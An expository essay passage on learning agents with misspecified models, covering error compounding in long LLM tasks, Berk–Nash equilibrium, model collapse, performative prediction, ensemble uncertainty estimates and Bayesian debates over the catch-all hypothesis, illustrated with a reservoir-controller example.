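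The replies refute the claim that unpredictability by itself caps an agent's performance, but unpredictability is still a problem for plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions with no chance to intervene. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) first criticizes a hypothetical plan of this kind, in which an AI says one carefully chosen thing to one person and sets off events that end in catastrophe. According to the same page, people could partly control the weather by adjusting their interventions every day, and it is doubtful that humans aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence.

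### Long tasks for language models

Language models that carry out long tasks face a similar problem, because each step builds on earlier ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, begin with a simple case. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. The longest task it can complete with probability s is therefore about

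H = ln s / ln p.

A model with 99 per cent accuracy per step can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, it can complete a task of about 693 steps at the same success rate. An improvement that looks negligible on a single-step test can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

Their experiments test whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word in a list. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet when the models answered without working through intermediate steps, even the best model's chance of an error-free run fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

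Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen proportion of errors. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate as the proportion of errors rose. The researchers suggest that models trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Each error in this task therefore makes later errors more likely.

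Larger models had the same weakness. Asking models to check their answers didn't fully fix it, but removing earlier turns from the history helped. Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have this weakness, even when every previous answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally reliable, these figures would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 540. The task is artificial, and a model could in principle add the numbers in parallel. The scoring also gives no credit for correcting mistakes. In a task that allows corrections, a model that errs on 1 per cent of steps but catches nine in ten of its errors in time would last as long as one that errs on 0.1 per cent.

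More realistic tests show that models have since become able to complete longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the longest its tasks can reliably measure. By Sinha's formula, a horizon more than four times as long means less than a quarter as many fatal errors per hour of work. But METR's estimates don't distinguish between making fewer mistakes and recovering from them better.

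## What happens when an agent's own actions and outputs shape its data?

A reading of the lake's level can correct the reservoir controller's running total because the level doesn't depend on the controller's estimates. Much of an agent's evidence is less independent, because the agent sees the results only of actions it took, and it chose those actions using its existing model. More experience may then leave a mistake in that model in place or even reinforce it.

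### Berk–Nash equilibrium

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false usually settles on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and which one that is depends on the data. An agent's own choices partly determine its data. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can come to rest. Suppose it takes each action x with probability σ(x), the true law gives outcomes the distribution Q, and hypothesis θ gives them the distribution Q_θ. The misfit of θ is

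K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) · KL(Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x)),

where the sum runs over the actions. An action that the agent never takes has a weight of zero, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about it without any penalty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this weighting by the agent's own policy decisive.

The agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium when two conditions hold:

- Every action it takes is optimal given its beliefs.
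- Its beliefs give probability only to hypotheses with the smallest misfit, K(σ, θ).

In a Nash equilibrium, the second condition would require correct beliefs. The two concepts coincide if the agent's hypotheses include the truth and all the best-fitting hypotheses make the same predictions for every action, including actions the agent doesn't take.

### A monopolist with the wrong demand curve

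In Esponda and Pouzo's main example, a firm with no costs charges a price of either 2 or 10. On average it sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. Its average revenue is therefore 68 or 20, and it should always charge 2. The firm doesn't know this. It assumes that

sales = a − b · price + noise,

with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The only line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, which the firm does not consider possible. For any a and b, it expects revenue of 2(a − 2b) at the low price and 10(a − 10b) at the high one, so the high price looks better whenever a is greater than 12b.

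Suppose the firm always charges 2. The values a = 40 and b = 3 predict sales of exactly 34, so they fit perfectly. But they also predict sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the firm raises its price.

Now suppose the firm always charges 10. Any values of a and b with a − 10b = 2 fit its data perfectly, and every such pair the firm considers possible predicts sales of at least 26.8 at the low price. Revenue would then be at least 53.6 instead of 20, so the firm cuts its price. At either price, the firm's data lead it to expect more revenue from the other.

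In the only equilibrium, the firm mixes two prices, charging 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one, and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. It expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one. Each would bring in 66.7, so it has no reason to prefer either price. Both sales forecasts are wrong, but the firm's true average revenue, (35 · 68 + 20)/36, is also 66.7 because the best-fitting b makes the errors in revenue cancel out. The firm therefore can't detect its mistake from average revenue, but it can from sales. It sells 33.1 units per period on average when it expects 32.6, and its forecast for the high price is off by much more.

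A firm that learns from its whole history can approach this mixture without randomising. Apart from noise, the high price looks better whenever the low price makes up more than 35/36 of past sales periods, and worse whenever it makes up less. The firm keeps switching prices, but its beliefs swing less as the record grows.

The swings don't die out if the firm has a short memory and fits its line only to, say, the last ten periods. Without noise, after ten periods at the low price of 2, the firm believes that b is 3 and charges 10. Adding that period to the record raises the best fit to b = 3.5, under which the low price looks better, by 66 to 50. The firm then charges 2 until the high-price period drops out of the record, when it again believes that b is 3 and the cycle repeats.

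### What experimentation fixes

An agent can also stay wrong because it explores too little, like the controller that never opens a gate because it believes this would crack the dam. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the agent's beliefs match what it observes and any errors concern actions it doesn't take. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains that a Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the best available fit, even if it is imperfect. The controller could correct its belief by opening the gate once, but the monopolist stays wrong even though it repeatedly charges both prices.

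Suppose the firm's owner requires it to charge 10 in at least 5 per cent of periods. The best-fitting b rises to about 3.45, so the firm correctly prefers the low price the rest of the time. But it still expects to sell 5.5 units at the high price, when it actually sells 2, and its average revenue falls from 66.7 to 65.6 because it charges the high price more often. Further experiments would change which false line the firm believes, but it can't learn the true one unless it considers steeper lines.

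How an agent experiments can matter more than how often it experiments. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent and nothing the instructor does affects them, but the instructor assumes that the second will equal the first plus some effect of the feedback.

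Say the instructor praises above-average performances and criticises the rest. If performances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the praised ones are on average 0.8 above the mean. The next performance is therefore, on average, 0.8 worse after praise and 0.8 better after criticism. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise some good performances too.

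This instructor often uses both kinds of feedback, so the problem is not a lack of exploration. If a coin toss decided between praise and criticism, the praised and criticized groups would have equally good first performances on average, and the instructor would correctly find no effect. The instructor would still wrongly expect a brilliant first performance to be followed by another. To correct that, the instructor needs a model that allows for regression to the mean.

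### Actions with lasting effects

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the definition to environments whose state depends on earlier actions. They weight the misfit by how often each combination of state and action occurs in the long run. In one example, a sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the monopolist assumes that past sales don't matter. Invented chances of a sale show what can follow:

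| | After a sale | After no sale |
|---|---|---|
| Price of 10 | 80% | 40% |
| Price of 13 | 70% | 20% |

A firm that always charges 10 makes a sale in two thirds of periods and earns 6.67 per period. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the firm believes that nobody would ever pay 13. Occasionally charging 13 would refute that belief, because the firm would make a sale in 53 per cent of those periods, which suggests revenue of 6.93 per period at that price.

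The firm therefore charges 13 more often. This reduces its sales, which lowers later demand, an effect its model leaves out. If it always charged 13, it would earn 5.2 and believe it could earn 5.6 by charging 10. It settles on charging 13 in 44 per cent of periods and earns 6.24, less than before the experiment, even though the experiment corrected a false belief. Charging 13 after a sale and 10 otherwise would be the best plan and earn 6.91 in the long run, but the firm can't find this plan because it ignores past sales.

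Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent cares little about the future, its behaviour can settle only at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. For a patient agent, their proof also requires the agent to expect that no action it could take would change its beliefs. Without this condition, the value assigned to an action in equilibrium can be wrong, because it is calculated with beliefs held fixed.

In their example, an agent gives even odds to two possibilities and can pay for the chance to make a risky investment next period. If its beliefs stayed fixed, it would expect 1.5 from the investment. But by then the agent will have learned which possibility is true and will find either way that the investment pays nothing, so it will take a safe 2/3 instead. An agent that anticipates this learning therefore values the chance much less.

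### Does behaviour settle down?

These theorems describe where learning can end, but they don't show that it will end. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, prove convergence for an agent with two actions. The agent must be Bayesian and choose whatever looks best for the current period. Its hypotheses must avoid certain exact ties, which a small random change to the hypotheses would remove. Under these conditions, the share of time the agent spends on each action converges with probability 1 to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, though the agent may keep switching between actions.

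The proof works for two actions because a single number, the share of one action, describes the agent's behaviour. To cycle forever, that number would have to pass the same points in both directions, but the direction of movement is fixed at almost every point. Mixtures of three actions form a triangle, where a path can loop without passing any point in both directions. Li and Oikonomou give an example with three or more actions in which the proportions never converge. They also show that, if a conjecture in complexity theory holds, no algorithm can find even an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of actions.

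Regular experimentation does not guarantee convergence either. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Feedback between beliefs, actions and evidence can keep such an agent from converging.

Even when an agent's actions converge, they cannot converge to every equilibrium. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack showed in 2021 that learning can end only at a narrower class, called uniform Berk–Nash equilibria. The 2026 paper narrows the possibilities further for agents with a continuous range of hypotheses.

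### Refitting a model to its own samples

A model's outputs can also become training data, for itself or for a successor. Suppose someone fits a normal distribution to 100 measurements by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the data most probable. They then draw 100 samples from the fitted distribution, discard the measurements and fit a new distribution to the samples.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, x̄. For n samples from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

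Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right has an expected value of nσ². The second has an expected value of σ², because the variance of a mean of n samples is σ²/n. Subtracting and dividing by n gives

expected fitted variance = σ²(1 − 1/n).

With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent each generation, so about 37 per cent (0.99^100) is left after 100 generations. A typical run keeps only about 13 per cent; the average is higher because it includes a few runs in which the variance grew. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would keep the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run would still shrink towards zero.

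The probability of rare events shrinks fastest. If the变variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean stays the same, the chance of an event more than three of the original standard deviations above the mean falls from one in 740 to about one in three million. If the reservoir controller refitted its rainfall model to simulated rain in this way, the model would eventually give severe storms a probability close to zero.

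The samples contain no information about the world beyond what was already in the model that produced them. A Bayesian learner that knew it had generated them would not update on them. The damage comes from treating them as new measurements and discarding the real ones collected earlier.

### The dispute over model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of decline and called it model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new data set, trained the next model on that and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well and produced strange, repetitive passages. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the decline was minor.

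Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't normally delete their old data. They studied linear regression in which each generation of the model adds its outputs to all the earlier data. The expected error then never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first generation's error, whereas it grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old. Their experiments with models of text, images and molecules showed the same contrast.

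Accumulation has a similar effect on the normal distribution. If each generation adds 100 samples and refits to everything so far, the k-th fit multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(100k²),

because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. These losses shrink so quickly that even after endless generations, 98.4 per cent of the expected variance is left. The original measurements become a negligible fraction of the data, but they still anchor the model because they influenced every later batch.

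A bounded error can still be harmful. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In a simpler case, if 1 per cent of an agent's data come from a generator that is too high by 1, the agent's estimate of the average will stay about 0.01 too high however much data it collects, just as more readings never removed the inflow gauge's offset.

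Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, that researchers used eight different definitions of collapse and that several of the worst scenarios depended on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all real data. The results for and against collapse are compatible, because keeping the original data prevents runaway decline, but if a fixed share of the data is flawed, collecting more of the same mixture won't remove the flaw. Developers can do better by labelling generated data or by filtering it with outside evidence, such as by testing generated code.

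### Forecasts that change the outcome

An agent's outputs can also change the world it is trying to predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper. They call a model stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data would not change it. They call a model optimal if it has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

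Suppose the reservoir controller publishes a weekly forecast, θ, of the chance of a water shortage. Households fill their tanks when the forecast is high, which drains the lake, so the true chance is

0.2 + 0.6θ.

If the controller starts with a forecast of 0, it observes shortages in 20 per cent of weeks and changes its forecast to 0.2. Shortages then occur in 32 per cent of weeks, so it changes its forecast again. It ends up at the stable forecast of 0.5, which matches the true chance of a shortage.

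It is also the least accurate one. If the controller's error is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome (1 for a shortage, 0 for none), the average error is 0.25 at a forecast of 0.5 and 0.20 at a forecast of 0. Each round of retraining improved the fit to the latest data but made the next data harder to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. With squared error, the chance of a shortage must change by less than one percentage point for each point of change in the forecast. If the chance were 1 − θ, where θ is the forecast, because households saved water after a warning, a controller that first forecast 0.2 would alternate between forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models are close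 together when the response is weak.

An optimal forecast may not be the one people want. A forecast of 1 also has an average error of 0.20, because it causes shortages in 80 per cent of weeks. Rewarding the controller only for accuracy does not favour the forecast that keeps shortages rare.

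## Can an agent tell what its model leaves out?

An agent that can't fill a gap in its model may still benefit from knowing the gap exists, because it could then act more cautiously, ask for help or collect a different kind of data. Many learning systems therefore estimate their epistemic uncertainty and report it with each prediction. These estimates usually come from comparing several models, and they can be low where the agent knows least.

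### Disagreement as a measure of ignorance

A common method is the deep ensemble. An engineer trains several neural networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and compares their predictions. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer. Elsewhere they may reach different answers, so disagreement should indicate epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian methods work similarly, but they draw several sets of weights from an approximate posterior instead of training separate networks.

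For the probability of an event, the usual score is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. Suppose half the networks forecast a 10 per cent chance of a flood and half forecast 90 per cent. The averaged forecast is 50 per cent, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each individual forecast has an entropy of 0.33, so the score is about 0.37. If every network forecasts 50 per cent, the score is zero. For a numerical prediction such as tomorrow's inflow, the score is the variance of the networks' predictions. Each network also estimates how noisy the outcome is, and the average of those estimates counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

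Young proves that this score can fail in two opposite ways. One occurs in the two-region example, where a hidden bit determines whether a label in region 1 has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of being 1. Engineers can train a network on many versions of this problem, half with each value of the bit, while giving it observations only from region 0. A forecast of 50 per cent for region 1 then gives the lowest average log loss, and every well-trained network converges on it. The networks therefore agree, although the true epistemic term is still 0.37 nats.

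In Young's experiment, the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training. The early figure was closer to the truth, but only because the networks still differed in their random starting weights. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes would not have revealed the problem, because the label is 1 half the time across many versions of the task.

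The opposite failure can occur when a network has more adjustable weights than data points, so that many settings fit the data perfectly. Suppose the reservoir controller's formula did include snow, as one weight times rainfall plus another times snowfall, but all its records came from winters without snow. The snow weight would not affect the error on those records, so training would leave it at its random starting value. If the engineer drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, an ensemble's predictions for a day with 40 units of snow would have a standard deviation of 4, or 40 if the starting weights were ten times as spread out. Engineers usually choose this spread to make training run smoothly, without considering what is known about snow.

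For linear models, Young shows that the ensemble's variance is α² times the squared length of the part of the new input that the training data don't cover, where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights. A Bayesian whose prior gave the true weights a standard deviation of τ would have τ² in place of α², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Young trained ensembles of 256 models, each with 60 weights, on 20 data points, and varied α over a range of about 300 to one. The measured variance was typically within 2 per cent of the formula, and it matched the Bayesian value only when α equalled τ.

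An engineer could fix this by drawing the starting weights from a well-founded prior and keeping training anchored to it. But the engineer would need to know roughly how much snow could matter, and the records don't show that. Most practical ensembles fall between Young's two cases, so these results don't determine how wrong any particular ensemble will be.

### Errors that look like noise

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, identify five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

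- Approximation error: even the best hypothesis in the class differs from the truth.
- Estimation bias: training steers the typical result away from the best hypothesis, for example because it favours smooth curves.
- Data uncertainty: another sample from the same source would have produced a different model.
- Procedural uncertainty: another random start, or another ordering of the same data, would have produced a different model.
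- Distributional uncertainty: the conditions of use differ from those of training.

The members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data, so their disagreement measures only procedural uncertainty. Training each member on a different resampling of the data also captures some data uncertainty. Neither method measures approximation error or estimation bias, because the members tend to make the same systematic mistakes.

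That mistake usually ends up in the estimate of noise. A network that predicts both an average and a noise level learns the noise level from the size of its own errors. If the true noise has variance σ² and the predicted average is wrong by b, the average squared error is

σ² + b²,

and the network attributes all of it to chance. The rainfall controller that fitted a straight line to a curve did this: its own error made up more than half of the noise variance it estimated. The members of an ensemble of such controllers would all settle on nearly the same slope, so they would report almost no epistemic uncertainty about the storm that they all mispredicted.

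Jiménez and colleagues show the same effect in a deep ensemble. They generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where there is much more. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations on the left, and its estimates there were high for aleatoric uncertainty and low for epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was true.

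They then measured how much the predictions varied by training networks on 20 fresh data sets, with 10 random starts for each. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was too low even as a measure of variance, and so were the estimates from the other methods they tried. A deployed agent usually can't run this check because it has only one history. The researchers suggest splitting a real data set into separate parts as an approximation.

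They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds and to check for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. Treating the estimates as lower bounds is a useful rule of thumb, but Young's snow-like case shows that it can fail, because widely spread starting weights can make the estimate far too high. Held-out data show bias only under the conditions they came from, so more data from light rain would not have shown the size of the error in a storm.

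Agents built on language models have other signals, such as the probability the model gave to each word it produced, or its answer when asked how confident it is. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such signals predict failure on customer-service tasks that involve talking to a user and operating software. It measured how often a failed task received a higher uncertainty score than a successful one; guessing would give 50 per cent. Across two models, two kinds of task and three signals, the results ranged from 47 to 69 per cent. This was a pilot study, and neither model is among the strongest now available. The signals also mix all kinds of uncertainty, so even a good result would not have shown what a model was missing.

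### What an agent can detect

When a missing part of the model affects what the agent observes, its predictions will fail, and it can measure how badly. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a measure of surprise for this. At each step, their agent's world model forms one belief about the current state from the past alone, and another after it receives the new observation. Surprise is the KL divergence between the two. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation s and means that differ by d, this is

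d² / (2s²).

If s is 2 cubic metres a second, an ordinary prediction error of 2 gives a surprise of 0.5 nats, while a snowmelt flood that raises the river by 40 gives 200. The inflow gauge's offset of 0.1 gives only about 0.001, which would be too small to distinguish from the effect of ordinary errors.

Zollicoffer and colleagues injected noise into the sensors of simulated vehicles and robots, and found that the world model's surprise grew with the noise. Their agent therefore uses the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise. In driving tests with up to five failed sensors, it kept more of its performance than agents without this mechanism, but at least one sensor always worked, and the agent had trained with sensors missing. For agents with a single sensor, the method rejects observations that the model reconstructs unusually badly, and uses the model's own predictions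 until the observations improve. The threshold for rejection is five standard deviations above the average error in normal conditions, so someone has to know which conditions are normal.

High surprise shows that the model and the observation conflict, but not which of them is wrong. If the reservoir controller used this method during its first snowmelt flood, it might switch off the river gauge and trust its forecast of a calm day. To tell whether the river is behaving in a new way or the gauge is broken, it would need a second instrument that fails for different reasons.

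Scientists face a related problem when they fit a slightly wrong simulator to data. *When precision exceeds fidelity* (Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing several simulators doesn't reveal an average error caused by an assumption they all share. The paper's method calculates how sensitive a result is to errors in each data point, then works out how a suspected error would change the result.

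The calculation is simple for the rainfall controller. Its slope is Σxy / Σx², where x is each day's rain and y the inflow, so an error in one day's inflow changes the slope by x / Σx² times that error. If the gauge had read inflow 0.1 too high throughout the period of light rain, the slope would be too high by 0.1 · Σx / Σx², or 0.15. For complex simulators, Yantovski-Barth and colleagues estimate the same sensitivities from 512 runs of an already fitted simulator, compared with about a million runs for the original fit.

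They applied this to the mass of a black hole, inferred from the motion of gas around it. Five models of the surrounding stars gave masses whose spread was 2 to 20 times the statistical uncertainty. All five assumed that the gas dims with distance from the centre in a particular, simple way. The researchers replaced that assumption with a flexible map of the gas, kept everything else fixed, and calculated how much this change would have shifted each mass. For three of the models, the lower-resolution data had given masses between 22 and 66 per cent too high. After correction, each model's results agreed across observations.

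The largest correction may be unreliable, because a check of the method's approximation failed for that model. More importantly, the researchers had to suspect the gas assumption and supply an alternative. The models also assumed that the gas moves in circles in a thin disc, and the calculation did not test that assumption.

Young offers a statistical test for a narrower question, whether familiar data can ever show which of several known laws is true. Data that can't distinguish the laws never lower the epistemic term, so a significant fall shows that the data can distinguish them. In ten runs on each pair of laws, the test always found a fall for the pair that differed under familiar conditions and never found one for the pair that didn't. Finding no fall proves little, because the data may distinguish the laws too slowly for the test to detect. The test also needs a complete list of the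 candidate laws.

### Why a Bayesian expects to be right

Even an ideal Bayesian may not do better than these estimators, because it is certain of its own long-run success even when its hypotheses leave out the truth.

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a forecaster who states the probability of rain each day and then finds out whether it rained. The forecaster is coherent, meaning that no set of bets they would accept is sure to lose them money. A rule such as "days when the forecast was about 30 per cent" selects days using only information available in advance. Dawid proves that if such a rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain that the proportion of rainy days among them will approach the average forecast for those days.

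The proof starts from the fact that a coherent forecast equals the expected value of the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), given everything the forecaster knows. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the difference between outcome and forecast therefore has an expected value of zero every day, whatever happened before. So the forecaster must believe that these differences will average out to zero over many days.

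Suppose that each day the forecaster also names a temperature that they think tomorrow has an even chance of exceeding. On 80 of the first 100 days, the next day's temperature is higher than the one they named. According to the forecaster's own beliefs, the outcomes were like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. An onlooker would conclude that the forecasts are too low and add a few degrees. The forecaster can't do this without abandoning their original beliefs, because today's forecast already takes the last 100 days into account.

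Forecasters are often badly calibrated, yet a coherent forecaster gives zero probability to staying that way forever. Dawid finds this troubling because of what Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving zero probability to anything that might happen. He concludes that forecasters should treat their own beliefs as they would a statistical program, and revise or replace them when the predictions go wrong. He admits that this is incoherent and not guaranteed to work better. He also wondered whether a coherent set of beliefs could correct its own calibration, but Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

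In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane accepts the theorem but is not worried by it. To have the beliefs it describes, a forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and every new meteorological theory, and decide in advance how to respond to each, which Kadane considers beyond human ability. Someone who had done this would have no reason to change their mind after 100 bad days, because their beliefs would already specify what to conclude from them. Kadane adds that no finite run of errors contradicts a claim about the infinite future. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and rejects long-run frequency altogether as a standard for judging probabilities.

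Dawid's theorem suggests a practical test for missing structure. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and a forecaster who thinks the days are independent eventually says 30 per cent every day. Over all days, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But if it rains on 60 per cent of the days that follow a rainy day, checking the forecasts on only those days exposes the mistake. The test works only if someone thinks of the right days to select.

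Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) makes a similar charge about learning the truth ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose the controller records whether each year has a flood and estimates the probability that floods will one day stop for good. No finite record can settle whether they will. Call the controller open-minded if, after any record, some further record would raise this probability to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. The years could then be flood-free until the probability reaches one half, have floods until it falls below one half, and alternate like this forever.

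Belot proves that the histories on which an open-minded agent fails are typical, in a topological sense. The other histories belong to a "meagre" set, one made up of countably many pieces that each leave gaps everywhere. Yet the agent assigns zero probability to failing, and Belot concludes that Bayesian theory requires a kind of arrogance.

The argument depends on whether topology is a good guide to what an agent should expect. By the same standard, a typical infinite series of coin tosses has no long-run proportion of heads, but few people would therefore expect a coin to behave that way. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is typical, even in Belot's sense, for several natural classes of problem, but that every sufficiently complex class contains some problems where success is not typical.

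Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the charge applies only to Bayesians who accept countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities is true must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. The rule excludes, for example, a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero but one is certain to win. A Bayesian who rejects the rule may doubt that they will ever reach the truth. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, agrees with Belot that standard probability can't properly express the idea that some hypotheses are forever out of reach, and proposes a nonstandard version that can.

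Whichever reply is right, an agent's certainty that it will succeed is not evidence that its hypotheses include the truth. The learner that assumed a fair coin favoured either heads or tails by three to one was certain it would find out which, but its beliefs swung between the two forever.

### The hypothesis that something else is true

An agent could try to be humble by adding one more hypothesis to its list, "none of the above". Philosophers call this the catch-all. It makes the list complete, so the truth is always on it, but Bayes' rule also needs to know how probable the catch-all makes each observation. That probability is

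P(observation | catch-all) = Σ P(h | catch-all) · P(observation | h),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h that the agent hasn't thought of. It can't calculate this without knowing what they are.

Suppose that before its first snowmelt flood, the controller gives the catch-all a probability of 1 per cent, and its rain formulas put the chance of such a flood at one in 1,000. If the catch-all put that chance at one half, the flood would raise the catch-all's probability to 83 per cent. At one in 1,000, the catch-all's probability would stay at 1 per cent, and at one in 100,000 it would fall to 0.01 per cent. The same flood could therefore lower or raise the controller's confidence in its formulas, depending on the chance the catch-all gave it.

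If the controller chose a figure, for instance by spreading the catch-all's forecasts evenly over every flow the river could carry, the catch-all would become an ordinary hypothesis about the river, which could itself be false. In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed that the agent should leave the catch-all's probabilities blank until someone states a new hypothesis.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists compare only the hypotheses they have stated. When they divide one posterior by another, the term for the catch-all cancels out. The controller can then learn that one rain formula is five times as probable as another, which is enough to choose the best available model. It can't learn whether either formula is probable, so it can't decide how far to trust the model it chooses.

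Kyle Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that history gives scientists reason to take the catch-all seriously. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out every alternative they can think of, but this method is reliable only if the true theory was among those they considered. Stanford argues that for fundamental theories it repeatedly wasn't, and that later scientists accepted alternatives that the earlier evidence had supported just as well.

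One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which particles from all over a parent's body collect in the reproductive organs and shape the offspring. He argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. This is the same mistake as assuming that the east stream feeds the west one without considering that snow might feed both.

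Critics such as Michael Devitt reply that scientific methods have improved, so past failures are a poor guide to present science. Stanford answers that peer review and the funding of large projects may make modern scientists less willing to explore unusual ideas. The argument's strength depends on how closely the past cases resemble the present one, and a few historical examples can't settle that.

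A track record can at least help an agent choose a starting probability for the catch-all. If 6 of 20 similar controllers in other valleys needed a new variable within ten years, 30 per cent would be a reasonable figure. But the controller couldn't learn from that record which variable was missing, or what to forecast in the meantime.

### Becoming aware of a new possibility

When an agent thinks of a new possibility, Bayes' rule doesn't specify how to adjust the existing probabilities to include it. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that they called reverse Bayesianism. The agent lowers the probabilities of its old possibilities by the same proportion, so their ratios don't change. If it later rules out the new possibility, Bayesian updating restores the original probabilities.

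For example, suppose the controller has recorded ten sudden rises in the river on days without rain at its gauges. The two possible causes it knows of are a storm beyond the ridge and a release of water from a small dam upstream. It attributed the six rises that came on warm days to storms and the other four to releases. It therefore gives storms a probability of 0.6 as the cause of the next rise, and releases 0.4. Then an engineer mentions snowmelt, and the controller gives it a probability of 0.4. Under reverse Bayesianism, storms and releases share the remaining 0.6 in their old ratio of three to two, so storms get 0.36 and releases 0.24.

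But the controller attributed the warm-day rises to storms only because it had no better explanation. Suppose snowmelt explains four of those six much better. That leaves two rises as evidence for storms, four for releases and four for snowmelt, so the probabilities should be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Storms go from one and a half times as probable as releases to half as probable, although the river records haven't changed.

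Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson made this kind of criticism in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021). In one of their cases, someone sees their partner, who claimed to be working late, enter a friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise birthday party. The new possibility makes an affair less probable relative to an ordinary friendship, which reverse Bayesianism forbids. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule is reasonable in some cases but isn't a general requirement of rationality.

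A defender of the rule could apply it earlier. The controller would return to the probabilities it had before the first rise, add snowmelt without changing the relative probabilities of storms and releases, and then use Bayes' rule to update again on all ten rises. This would correct the mistake about storms, but only if the controller had kept the original records, including each day's temperature. An agent that stored only the figures 0.6 and 0.4 couldn't do it. Steele and Stefánsson's objection would also still apply if the agent's earliest beliefs already depended on which possibilities it had in mind.

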